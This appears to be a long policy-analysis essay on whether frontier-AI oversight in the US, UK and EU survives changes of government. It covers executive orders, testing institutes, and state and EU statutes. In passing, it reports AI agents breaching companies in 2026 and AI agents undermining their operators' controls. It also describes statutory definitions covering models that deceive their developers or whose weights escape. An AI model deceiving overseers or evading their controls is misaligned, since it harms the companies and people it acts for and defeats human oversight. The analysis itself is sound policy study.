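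Trump's officials renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and told it to act as the industry's main contact in government. They kept the voluntary testing, which Davis Wright Tremaine traces to the Biden administration. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic said they were still working with the centre. By May 2026 it was signing new agreements to test whether AI models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, according to the National Law Review. A news report in techyes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026) names Google, Microsoft and xAI as the companies that agreed that month.

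The change of president therefore ended the compulsory reports but not the voluntary tests. The tests were useful to the new administration, which was also worried about weapons and hacking, and they required nothing that developers had not agreed to. Developers valued them too, and in 2026 OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

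The centre has since weakened. In April 2026, the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. By October, the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). That month, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

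Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The administration could make the change informally because no statute fixes whom the centre reports to.

The Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that in August members of Congress began asking why. The halt seems to cover only its reports on how safely particular models behave, because it has continued to publish other work. In October, the centre and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents that undermine their operators' controls, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

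The same month, Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 models and found that they usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous. The partnership has lasted through both renamings, but it was announced in February 2025 and so has not yet been through a change of president.

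### From fighting state laws to reviewing models

In December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 against state regulation of AI. A president cannot cancel a state law, so the order told agencies to use powers they already had. The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws and refer them to a new litigation team at the Justice Department. The Justice Department set up the team in January, but the Commerce Department still had not finished its evaluation in May, the National Law Review reported. Work at two other agencies had also stalled, and the state laws remained in effect. Outsiders generally cannot sue an agency for missing a deadline that only the president has set.

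By then Anthropic had previewed Claude Mythos, a model that raised new fears in the administration about how quickly attackers could exploit software flaws. In early May, officials were reportedly considering requiring developers to get government clearance before releasing certain models. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's review of drugs. Such a requirement would have been stricter than anything in Biden's order.

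The White House settled on voluntary reviews instead. Trump abruptly postponed signing an order in late May, after the White House had already invited AI executives to watch (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The version he signed on June 2 was nearly identical. According to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the two notable differences were that it cut the review period to 30 days (some industry officials had wanted 14) and added the Commerce Secretary to the list of officials to consult.

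About a month passed between the first reports of a clearance system and the signing of the order. Congress could hardly have acted as fast, which is a strong argument for discretion when a new model creates a sudden danger. But discretion also let Trump weaken the planned reviews just as quickly.

### What the June order leaves to officials

The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, cites the president's authority under the Constitution and the laws, but no particular statute. It places no duty on developers and bars reading its section on frontier models as authorising mandatory licensing.

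Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* argues that the new order goes further than Biden's, which compelled companies to share test results but did not encourage them to share the models themselves. That is true of the two orders, but Biden's institute had obtained access to models through separate agreements. The government has therefore given up its right to test results and kept only the access to models that companies choose to give.

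The 30 days come before a developer releases a model to "other trusted partners", organisations that get early access partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The order sets no interval between that release and the public one. It is unclear when the 30 days would start if a developer released a model straight to the public.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the order covers, using a classified measure of their hacking capabilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order, although CAISSI might test it under a separate agreement. The NSA director is supposed to consult several officials about coverage, but the order does not name the Commerce Secretary among them.

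The Commerce Secretary has a say in the design of the voluntary framework, including the selection of trusted partners, through the director of NIST. But developers are to select those partners with "the Federal Government", and the order does not specify who makes the final decision. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the order also does not specify how officials might obtain a model if its developer declined to take part. Because the Commerce Department runs export controls, which are mandatory, a developer might hesitate to refuse a request that the department supported.

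The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It recommends that federally funded research centres check the assessments and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, since none exist.

Officials had finished the voluntary framework by August 4, close to the order's 60-day deadline. This was weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the White House met the largest developers that day but kept the terms private, which annoyed smaller labs. The White House still had not published the terms more than a month later, according to CBS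 News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

A later administration could leave the order in place but stop reviewing models, because the order gives nobody a right to sue over it.

### Promises and a task force

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House accord. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, an external auditor, and a board committee to oversee the process. The accord has no statutory basis, and its text says only that it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time". According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), Biden had obtained voluntary promises from AI companies in July and September 2023. Presidents of both parties have therefore relied on this approach.

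Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) warns that regulators or private parties could still sue a company that breaks its promise over unfair or deceptive practices, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission could act if a public company had misled investors. Over time, the promised controls could also affect what counts as reasonable care, even for companies that never signed. But lawsuits over deception depend on somebody having been misled, so a company that openly withdrew from the accord would probably face much less legal risk.

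The accord may also create a legal risk for companies that comply with it. They agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Congress could exempt such meetings from antitrust law, but a president cannot do so by signing an accord.

On the same day, Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their communications. NIST began changing its language, but the statutory definition of artificial intelligence stayed the same because only Congress can amend it. According to Arnold & Porter, Trump's science adviser had until late November to propose a new definition. Its adoption by Congress could change what existing AI laws cover.

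In a social media post on October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The post gave no indication of the group's authority, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. Nothing released at the time gave it a role in enforcing the accord. The Force appears to have no power of its own to make a developer do anything, though its members still have the powers of their own offices. For example, Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for deceiving consumers.

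The Force has 120 days to report. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter proposes examining whether the law should require AI labs to report security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards to the government. So the administration that cancelled Biden's reporting duty is considering a different one. Representative Lori Trahan complained that the Force lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress.

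### Britain's institute and its missing bill

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the UK AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the time of an international summit on AI risk at Bletchley Park. It was part of a government department and had no statute of its own. Companies gave it access to their models voluntarily.

Labour won the election of July 2024 and kept the institute. In February 2025, ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on crime and national security and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Four months later, the Trump administration removed "safety" from the American institute's name, so governments of the left and right made similar changes. In November 2026, after Labour had changed prime minister, the British institute was still much better funded than the American centre, which gets $10 million a year according to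 the Associated Press.

Labour had also promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new government's legislative plans, mentioned such rules but did not name a bill. That November, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a bill would make companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and give the institute independence from ministers. Two years later, the government still had not introduced it.

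Ministers reportedly delayed the bill partly to stay aligned with the new Trump administration. If so, an American election affected British legislation. Veto points do not explain the delay, because Labour had a large majority in the Commons. The institute was already testing models with the companies' consent, which may also have made a statute seem less urgent. But it still has no legal power to demand access to a model, and a future government could close it without repealing an act.

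### Why these cases cannot settle the question

Three of these policies passed from one party to another: Biden's reporting duty, the American institute and the British institute. None had a dedicated statute, so that lack cannot explain why the reporting duty ended on the new president's first day while both institutes survived.

Polarisation probably explains part of the difference. Republicans had campaigned against Biden's order, while both main British parties supported the institute, so Labour had no reason to undo its rival's programme. The institutes also offered new governments technical expertise at low cost and required nothing of companies. The reporting duty was compulsory, which gave a president who wanted less regulation more reason to cancel it. There are too few cases to separate these explanations.

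Trump inherited no federal statute on frontier models, so the record also lacks the most useful comparison. He might have left such a statute unenforced, as he did with the TikTok ban. Even a longer list of orders and statutes could be misleading, because presidents often use orders when they cannot get a policy through Congress. Orders therefore tend to contain policies that the other party already opposes, and those policies might have been fragile in any legal form.

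Three cases can establish little about how likely a policy without its own statute is to survive a change of party. If each policy has a 50 percent chance of surviving, independently of the others, the probability that exactly two of three survive is 3 × 0.5² × 0.5, or about 38 percent. If each has an 80 percent chance, the probability is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, which is also about 38 percent, so the fact that two of the three policies survived fits both rates equally well.

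There is better evidence that discretion lets oversight start sooner. Both institutes were testing models within about a year of their founding. Britain might still have no institute if Sunak had waited for a statute.

An institute can survive without making anyone safer. AI agents broke into companies in 2026 while both institutes were operating, although there might have been more break-ins without them. A better measure would be how often developers fixed or held back a model because of what government testers found. OpenAI gave one example in September 2025. The American centre had found two flaws that could have let an attacker take control of the computer ChatGPT Agent was using, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Now that the centre has stopped publishing reports on particular models, the public depends mainly on companies to disclose such cases.

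## What enacted AI laws fix and what they leave open

Three American states and the European Union have passed statutes on frontier models, which a new leader cannot repeal alone. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027, although some of the Illinois duties begin a year later. The EU's AI Act has covered developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The table compares these laws with SB 1047, the stricter bill that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed in September 2024.

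| Question | SB 1047, California (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York (as amended) | SB 315, Illinois | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the coverage threshold? | The statute until 2027, then an agency with a board's approval | The statute | The statute | The statute | The statute, but the Commission can amend it or designate a model |
| Who sets the content of duties? | The statute (a duty of reasonable care), with agency guidance and audit rules | The developer, on ten topics listed in the statute | The developer, on the same topics; a state office can add reporting duties | The developer, on the same topics; an outside auditor checks compliance | The statute in outline, a code of practice in detail |
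| Who can stop a model? | A court, if the attorney general asks | Nobody | Nobody on safety grounds | Nobody on safety grounds | The Commission |
| Who enforces? | The attorney general | The attorney general | The attorney general, and the office for missing filings | The attorney general, and an emergency agency for missing filings | The Commission, through its AI Office |
| How does the law change? | Yearly agency regulations, or a new act | A new act, after yearly recommendations | A new act, or office rules on reporting | A new act, after yearly recommendations | Delegated acts, a revised code, or new legislation |
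| When does it expire? | Never | Never | Never | Never | Never, but the power to amend the threshold comes up for renewal in 2029 |

### Who decides which models count

The three state laws use the same thresholds for computation and revenue. New York took them from California when it amended its act, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Each legislature would have to act to change the thresholds in all three states.

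California's legislators knew that the threshold would become outdated. They wrote in their findings, which AGORA reproduces, that smaller models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed" then. The Department of Technology must send its first recommendations by January 1, 2027. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check. It must also follow a federal definition where that suits the law's purposes.

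SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have let officials change its computation threshold themselves. The state's Government Operations Agency would have reset the threshold every year from 2027, with the approval of a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. If the agency missed its first deadline, the original 10^26 would have stayed in force, so a hostile administration could not have made the law ineffective by doing nothing. But it could have done so by raising the threshold, because the governor would have appointed five of the board's nine members, subject to Senate confirmation, and could have dismissed them at any time.

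The agency also could not change the requirement that a model cost more than $100 million to train, a figure that rose only with inflation. This limit would have mattered more each year as computation got cheaper. If a training run cost $150 million and the price of computation then halved, the same run would cost $75 million and fall outside the law, however low the agency set the other threshold. The law would therefore not have covered a dangerous model that was cheap to train.

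The EU's threshold is easier to change. The Commission can amend the 10^25 figure by delegated act and use guidelines to decide which models count as general-purpose. Its July 2025 guidelines use 10^23 operations as a rough indication. The delegated power lasts for five years from August 1, 2024 and renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end. That deadline is about May 1, 2029, weeks before the next European election, so any objection from Parliament would have to come from its outgoing members.

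### Duties that developers write for themselves

New York and Illinois copied California's arrangement, in which large developers write their own safety frameworks. Each framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and manages risks from models it uses only internally. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks required in California and New York as identical, but the wording of the requirements differs slightly. California requires developers to describe how they "approach" each topic, while New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" it. A strict attorney general in New York might interpret that wording as demanding more of developers.

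SB 1047 set more requirements in its own text. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to be able to shut it down fully and to write a protocol precise enough for an outsider to check compliance. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties, of $500 million in damage from certain causes, or of other harms of "comparable severity". An agency would have issued guidance each year on what these duties meant. These provisions would have given a good deal of discretion to judges and the attorney general as well as the agency.

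A fixed definition can also be wrong from the start. SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents", and most of its definition depends on death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its own developer, outside a test designed to elicit deception, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 apparently killed nobody and did far less than a billion dollars in damage, so California law probably did not require anybody to report them unless a model also deceived its developer in that way. SB 1047 would have covered a model that acted without a user's request, or whose weights escaped, whenever this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. It would have given developers 72 hours to report such an incident, while SB 53 generally allows 15 days.

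New York copied the narrow definition but created a way to correct it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and authorises it to consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office could probably use this power to require reports of near misses. A later superintendent of the department could repeal that rule, but the statutory duties would remain. This arrangement is close to the floor that did best in the illustrative loss model, but it applies only to information, and the office has no comparable power to require safer models.

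Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting January 1, 2028. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier models and no financial interest in the developer, and its fee cannot depend on the result. It sees unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Because the act refers to generally accepted standards and best practices, audits can improve without an amendment. But the auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework, so a company with a lax framework could pass every year.

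The EU's AI Act fixes developers' general duties and leaves the details to a code of practice. It requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code, which independent experts drafted for the AI Office and published in July 2025, sets reporting deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must show that it complies in some other way. A future Commission could encourage a weaker code without amending the act.

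### Who can stop a dangerous model

SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have let the attorney general ask a court for an order against a developer, while SB 53 allows only fines of up to $1 million per violation. SB 1047 also tied its largest fines to the cost of training. For a model trained with $500 million of computation, the fine could have reached $50 million for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat, and $150 million for a later one.

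New York and Illinois bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This resembles a licence requirement, but the statement contains little more than names, addresses, owners and contacts, and officials cannot refuse it because a model is dangerous. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company the rule covers. Attorneys general in both states can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the main duties and up to $3 million for later ones.

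Only the EU gives a regulator power over the model itself. Since August 2026, the Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can use this power to respond to a danger that no legislator foresaw, but it may choose not to.

A hostile governor could relax very little in the state laws, because they never gave officials much power over models. The laws are more vulnerable to an attorney general who brings no cases. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under these acts, so an inactive attorney general can leave most of the text without effect. Voters in all three states elect the attorney general separately from the governor, which in principle makes it less likely that a single election changes both offices.

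New York and Illinois also made their oversight harder to defund. Both charge large developers a share of administrative costs, while California relies on existing departments. A legislature could still stop an office from spending the money, but it could not claim that doing so saves taxpayers money.

### California and New York as a test of political hazard

The theory that officials bind their successors because they fear losing power implies that Democrats in California and New York would have preferred the flexibility of an agency. They have held California's governorship since 2011 and New York's since 2007, and they have large majorities in both legislatures, so they had little reason to protect an AI law from Republicans.

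SB 1047 fits that prediction well. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), even the March 2024 version included a state body to oversee frontier development. The board in the final bill had very little political insulation, because its members served at the pleasure of the politicians who appointed them.

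A year later the same state enacted SB 53, which gives officials almost no discretion. The governor's veto can explain much of the difference. California's legislature has not overridden a governor in more than forty years, so legislators had to write a bill that Newsom would sign. Steptoe notes that SB 53 reflects the work of Newsom's own expert group and omits the "kill switch" and audits of earlier proposals. Fear of the other party cannot explain the difference, because neither the governor nor the state's electoral outlook had changed.

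Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047 does not explain the design of SB 53. According to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, he objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost instead of by how people used them. SB 53 also regulates by size, and it removed the agency that could have corrected the threshold. It reduced the burden on developers by dropping the release ban, the audits and the heavy fines. Several large AI companies had opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Lobbying and the governor's wish to keep the industry in California therefore explain SB 53's content better than his published objection.

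Money probably mattered too. California had budget shortfalls in both years, and a new board would have needed staff. SB 53 gave its tasks to existing departments, and its plan for a public computing cluster takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

Moe's version of the theory concerns interest groups more than parties, which makes the test less clear. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists three advocacy organisations as the source of SB 53. These groups are weaker than the companies they want to regulate, whichever party governs, so they might want a fixed text even in a one-party state. But two of them had also sponsored SB 1047, which provided for an agency. If they had mainly feared losing influence over officials, they would have asked for a fixed text in 2024. It seems more likely that they wanted a regulator, failed to get one and accepted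 a fixed text instead.

New York's law ended up giving officials more discretion than California's. The legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that barred developers from deploying models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, but Davis Polk reports that her approval depended on amendments to bring it closer to California's law. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments removed the deployment ban and moved day-to-day oversight. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that developers will send their reports to a new office instead of the attorney general.

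That change moved power from a separately elected official to a department whose head the governor nominates. A governor who feared that a Republican would soon replace her would have had reason to resist it. Hochul had won by only about six points in 2022 and faced another election in 2026, so the risk was not negligible. Her choice fits the theory only if she expected to win. A simpler explanation, that governors like to control the agencies that administer their laws, fits whatever she expected. But that explanation is a poor fit for California, where Newsom vetoed a bill that would have given him a majority of a new board.

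Republicans in these states often supported the laws anyway, and the sponsors had no need to bind those who did. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) gives the New York Senate vote as 58 to 1. *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate* (Varona, 2026) reports that the Illinois House vote was unanimous. California was more divided. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a Senate vote of 29 to 8 and only Democratic sponsors.

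### Fear of Washington

State legislators had to worry about opposition from the federal government. Congress had considered and rejected a moratorium on state AI laws a few months before Newsom signed SB 53, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). Hochul signed the RAISE Act days after President Trump's order against such laws, according to the National Law Review.

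A state cannot protect its statute from federal preemption, and SB 53 expressly yields where federal law preempts it. States can still make preemption harder to justify. If their laws match, companies have less reason to complain about a patchwork of state rules, and a narrow transparency law gives Congress less to object to than a ban on risky models. Fear of preemption could explain why New York copied California's definitions. It also fits Newsom's signing statement, which described the law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

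Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, said more directly that Congress and the president should be passing similar laws but had been unwilling to, according to the Springfield Business Journal. Dougherty (2026) cites lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 percent of the American AI market. A new governor in one of them could not free developers from the matching duties in the other two, although a single act of Congress could still remove them all.

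The three laws also let developers meet incident-reporting duties by following federal rules that are at least as strict. In California and New York, officials may approve such rules by regulation and must withdraw approval if the rules become too weak. Illinois will accept federal rules as a substitute only if they also require independent audits. If a president relaxed a federal reporting standard, developers would therefore have to follow state law again, unless Congress had preempted it.

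### The EU's vote before its election

The EU finished its AI Act just before an election, so it should be a good test of whether lawmakers use statute to bind their successors. The Parliament approved the act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, governments gave final approval in May, and Europeans voted in June. Polls had long predicted gains for the right. If the outgoing majority had that aim, we would expect the act itself to set out the duties for frontier models.

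The EU AI Act left many decisions to others. The Commission can change the threshold, and the AI Office manages the code. A new Commission would take office within months. The act fixes other things in detail, including its list of high-risk uses and the dates when duties begin, but negotiators had drafted most of those provisions long before the election was near.

The large majority makes insulation an unlikely motive. The centre-right European People's Party voted for the act and remained the largest group after June, so its members were mostly binding themselves. The negotiations over general-purpose models offer a better explanation. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy were pressing for self-regulation, while the Parliament wanted binding duties. A code of practice let both sides claim success and postponed the technical arguments. The election mattered mainly as a deadline,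 since negotiators who failed to finish by spring would have had to resume with a new Parliament. Such deadlines tend to produce delegation, because negotiators can choose who will settle a question faster than they can settle it themselves.

### Laws that changed before they took effect

In May 2024, Colorado passed a broad AI act that required companies to take care that "high-risk" systems, used for decisions on matters such as jobs and loans, did not discriminate. It did not regulate frontier models as such. Colorado delayed the start date from February to June 30, 2026, and Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026, so the original never applied. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Companies must instead tell people when an automated system contributed to an adverse decision,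 and in some cases let them correct their data and ask for a human review.

A statute offers little protection when the lawmakers who passed it change their minds. No state election explains Colorado's reversal, since Polis signed both laws, Democrats controlled the legislature throughout, and the same majority leader sponsored both. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* says the second had broad bipartisan support.

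Industry pressure and doubts about the drafting both played a part. Polis voiced concerns when he signed the first act and asked for revisions before it took effect, according to the National Law Review. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports fears that technology companies would avoid the state, and describes several years of negotiation between them and consumer advocates. The two explanations are hard to separate, because companies that dislike a duty also have a reason to call it unworkable. But legislators removed the duty to prevent discrimination when they could have clarified it, which suggests that drafting was not the only problem.

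The 2024 federal election added outside pressure. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the change partly to the Trump administration's efforts to preempt state laws. The act also faced a challenge in federal court, as Lowenstein Sandler recounts, and the state's attorney general had promised temporarily not to enforce it. Still, Polis asked for changes six months before Trump won, so federal pressure may have hastened the rewrite but did not start it. Polis also supported a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws, which the privacy group EPIC criticised, so party affiliation would have been a poor guide to who threatened the act in Colorado.

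The EU's 2026 amendments, known as the Omnibus, are a milder case. They postponed the main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. The drafting explanation is stronger here, because the act relied on technical standards to specify what companies had to do, and the European standards bodies were far behind schedule. Without a delay, companies would have had to meet requirements whose details had not yet been written.

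Industry had also asked for more time, and the new Parliament was more receptive to deregulation than the old one. But Ursula von der Leyen led the Commission both when it proposed the act in 2021 and when it proposed the delay in 2025, so the delay was not a successor undoing a rival's work. The amendments also added a ban on AI tools that create intimate images of people without their consent, which a majority intent only on deregulation is unlikely to have added. The election may have affected the speed and scope of the changes, but the missing standards would have caused trouble under any majority.

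The Commission's Omnibus proposal would have started the high-risk duties some months after the Commission confirmed that the standards were ready, and by set final dates at the latest. The Parliament and the governments chose to fix the dates themselves. This gave companies certainty but prevented the Commission from starting the duties earlier. If the standards are late again, legislators will have to either amend the act a second time or apply duties that companies cannot interpret.

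Colorado's act, the EU's high-risk duties and the first version of New York's law all changed before they applied. SB 53 and the EU's core duties for general-purpose models had already taken effect, and they survived 2026 largely intact. A long delay before a law starts gives opponents time to organise before anyone benefits from it. SB 53 came into force three months after Newsom signed it, whereas Colorado had allowed more than 20 months, and the EU two years for most high-risk systems. But the laws that survived also demanded less of companies, which may be the real reason they lasted. Illinois will be another test, because its audits begin almost 18 months after Pritzker signed the act, and legislators will meet before then.

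### What is known about compliance

Any evidence on compliance has to come from California and the EU, because the New York, Illinois and new Colorado laws are not yet in force. The Colorado Attorney General's Office has been taking comments on its unfinished regulations, which it must adopt before January 1, 2027.

In California, publication has been the easiest duty to verify. Anthropic published a framework for complying with SB 53 in December 2025, before it had to. It is harder to establish whether companies follow their frameworks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cyber risk. OpenAI denied this, arguing that the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also act autonomously for long periods. The dispute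 shows a weakness in letting companies write their own duties, since an ambiguous promise is difficult to enforce. Only the attorney general could have asked a court to resolve it.

Incident reports will give the public limited information. SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law, and California's emergency office is required to publish only anonymised totals, starting on January 1, 2027. A low total could mean that models were safe, that companies failed to report, or that the law's definition of an incident excluded what went wrong. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

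In the EU, most leading developers signed the code of practice in 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories promised to comply, but the Commission could not fine anybody for breaking the rules for general-purpose models until August 2, 2026. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring them into line. None of these laws has yet produced public data that could show whether it reduced the risk of a severe accident.

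## What lawmakers in Congress proposed as control changed hands

If lawmakers bind their successors because they fear losing office, the bills of 2025 and 2026 should reflect that. Republicans controlled both houses of Congress and had reason to expect defeat, so they would have tried to write their AI policy into statute before losing control. Democrats now face two years with a president who opposes them, so they would be drafting detailed duties that leave his officials little discretion.

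Republicans could expect losses in the 2026 midterms, because the president's party has lost House seats in all but two midterm elections since the Second World War. On November 3, 2026, they lost control of both the House and the Senate. The new majorities take office in January 2027, and President Trump keeps his veto until January 2029. By Lau and colleagues' seat counts, Democrats will be four votes short of the 60 they need to end Senate debate. To override a veto, they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

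### What the FRONTIER Act would fix in statute

The most detailed of the bills is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party, so the text is a compromise and does not show what either party would have written alone.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would place some duties directly on any frontier developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue. The developer would have to publish a safety framework within a year of enactment, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance. These duties would apply even if the Commerce Department did nothing.

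A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would make most other decisions. The commerce secretary would appoint this official, and the bill provides no fixed term or protection from dismissal. The under secretary would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, covering the minimum content of safety frameworks, licences for private bodies that verify the largest developers' precautions, and which changes to a model or framework trigger new duties. If Congress passed the bill in early 2027, the rules would be due that year, too early for the Congress elected in 2028 to cancel them by the fast procedure. But the bill provides no automatic fallback if the rules are late.

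| Clause | What a laxer successor could do | What a stricter successor could do |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' duty to publish and follow a framework | Decline to enforce it | Add minimum requirements by rule |
| Outside verification of the largest developers | License no verifiers | Order extra assessments at any time |
| Coverage thresholds | Raise them by rule | Nothing, without a new act |
| Emergency orders | Let them lapse | Renew them every 90 days, with a new finding each time |
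| Exclusive federal means of restricting a model | Ignore it | Use no other power on the same ground |
| Preemption of state laws | Weaken federal rules without states filling the gap | Strengthen federal rules |

An under secretary could stop the verification duty from ever starting. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier within a year after the under secretary first licensed one with room for new clients. The 180-day deadline covers only the rules for licensing. An under secretary could therefore publish those rules on time, find every applicant inadequate, and leave the developers with no duty to hire anyone.

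Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary could raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, but could not lower them. The bill's own criteria weigh against this limit. Under those criteria, the thresholds should cover the models that pose a catastrophic risk and take account of better algorithms, which are a reason to lower a computation threshold. The best arrangement in the illustrative loss model was a floor that officials could tighten but never loosen, whereas the Act lets officials loosen coverage but not tighten it. The sponsors may have wanted to keep ordinary models out as computation gets cheaper, or to reassure small companies that a zealous official could not add them later.

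The bill's emergency orders would also favour a laxer successor. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, and a final order after 90 days unless the secretary renewed it. A final order issued on January 1, 2029 would lapse on April 1, about ten weeks after the inauguration, and the new secretary would not have to sign or explain anything. Keeping the model off the market for a full presidential term would take about fifteen renewals, and the developer could challenge each one in court.

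Another clause makes these orders the only federal means of restricting a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. It covers every federal official, "including the President", and lets developers sue if anyone tries another route. This would usefully stop a president from using a vague safety claim to punish a company he disliked without making findings that a court could review. But like a similar limit in Anthropic's draft bill, the clause mainly constrains presidents who want more restrictions, because they could not turn to the Defense Production Act or an old trade law if the secretary's power proved too narrow.

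State attorneys general are the bill's main protection against a passive federal government. They could opt in to receive incident reports and sue for up to $1 million a day per violation. But they would opt in under regulations that the under secretary "may" write, so a hostile official could try to keep them out by not writing any. The US attorney general could also put a state's case on hold by suing the same developer for the same violations. If that suit ended in a binding settlement with a small penalty, the state probably couldn't continue its own case.

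### Preemption binds other governments too

Most of the devices in this theory let today's majority limit what the next one can do. Preemption also limits other governments now in office. A federal statute that overrides state AI laws binds all 50 state legislatures, including those the other party controls, and continues to bind them after the party that passed it loses Congress. Republicans had a strong reason to want this in 2026. According to Lau and colleagues, the November elections raised the number of Democratic governors to 30 and gave the party new attorneys general in five states, including Texas and Ohio.

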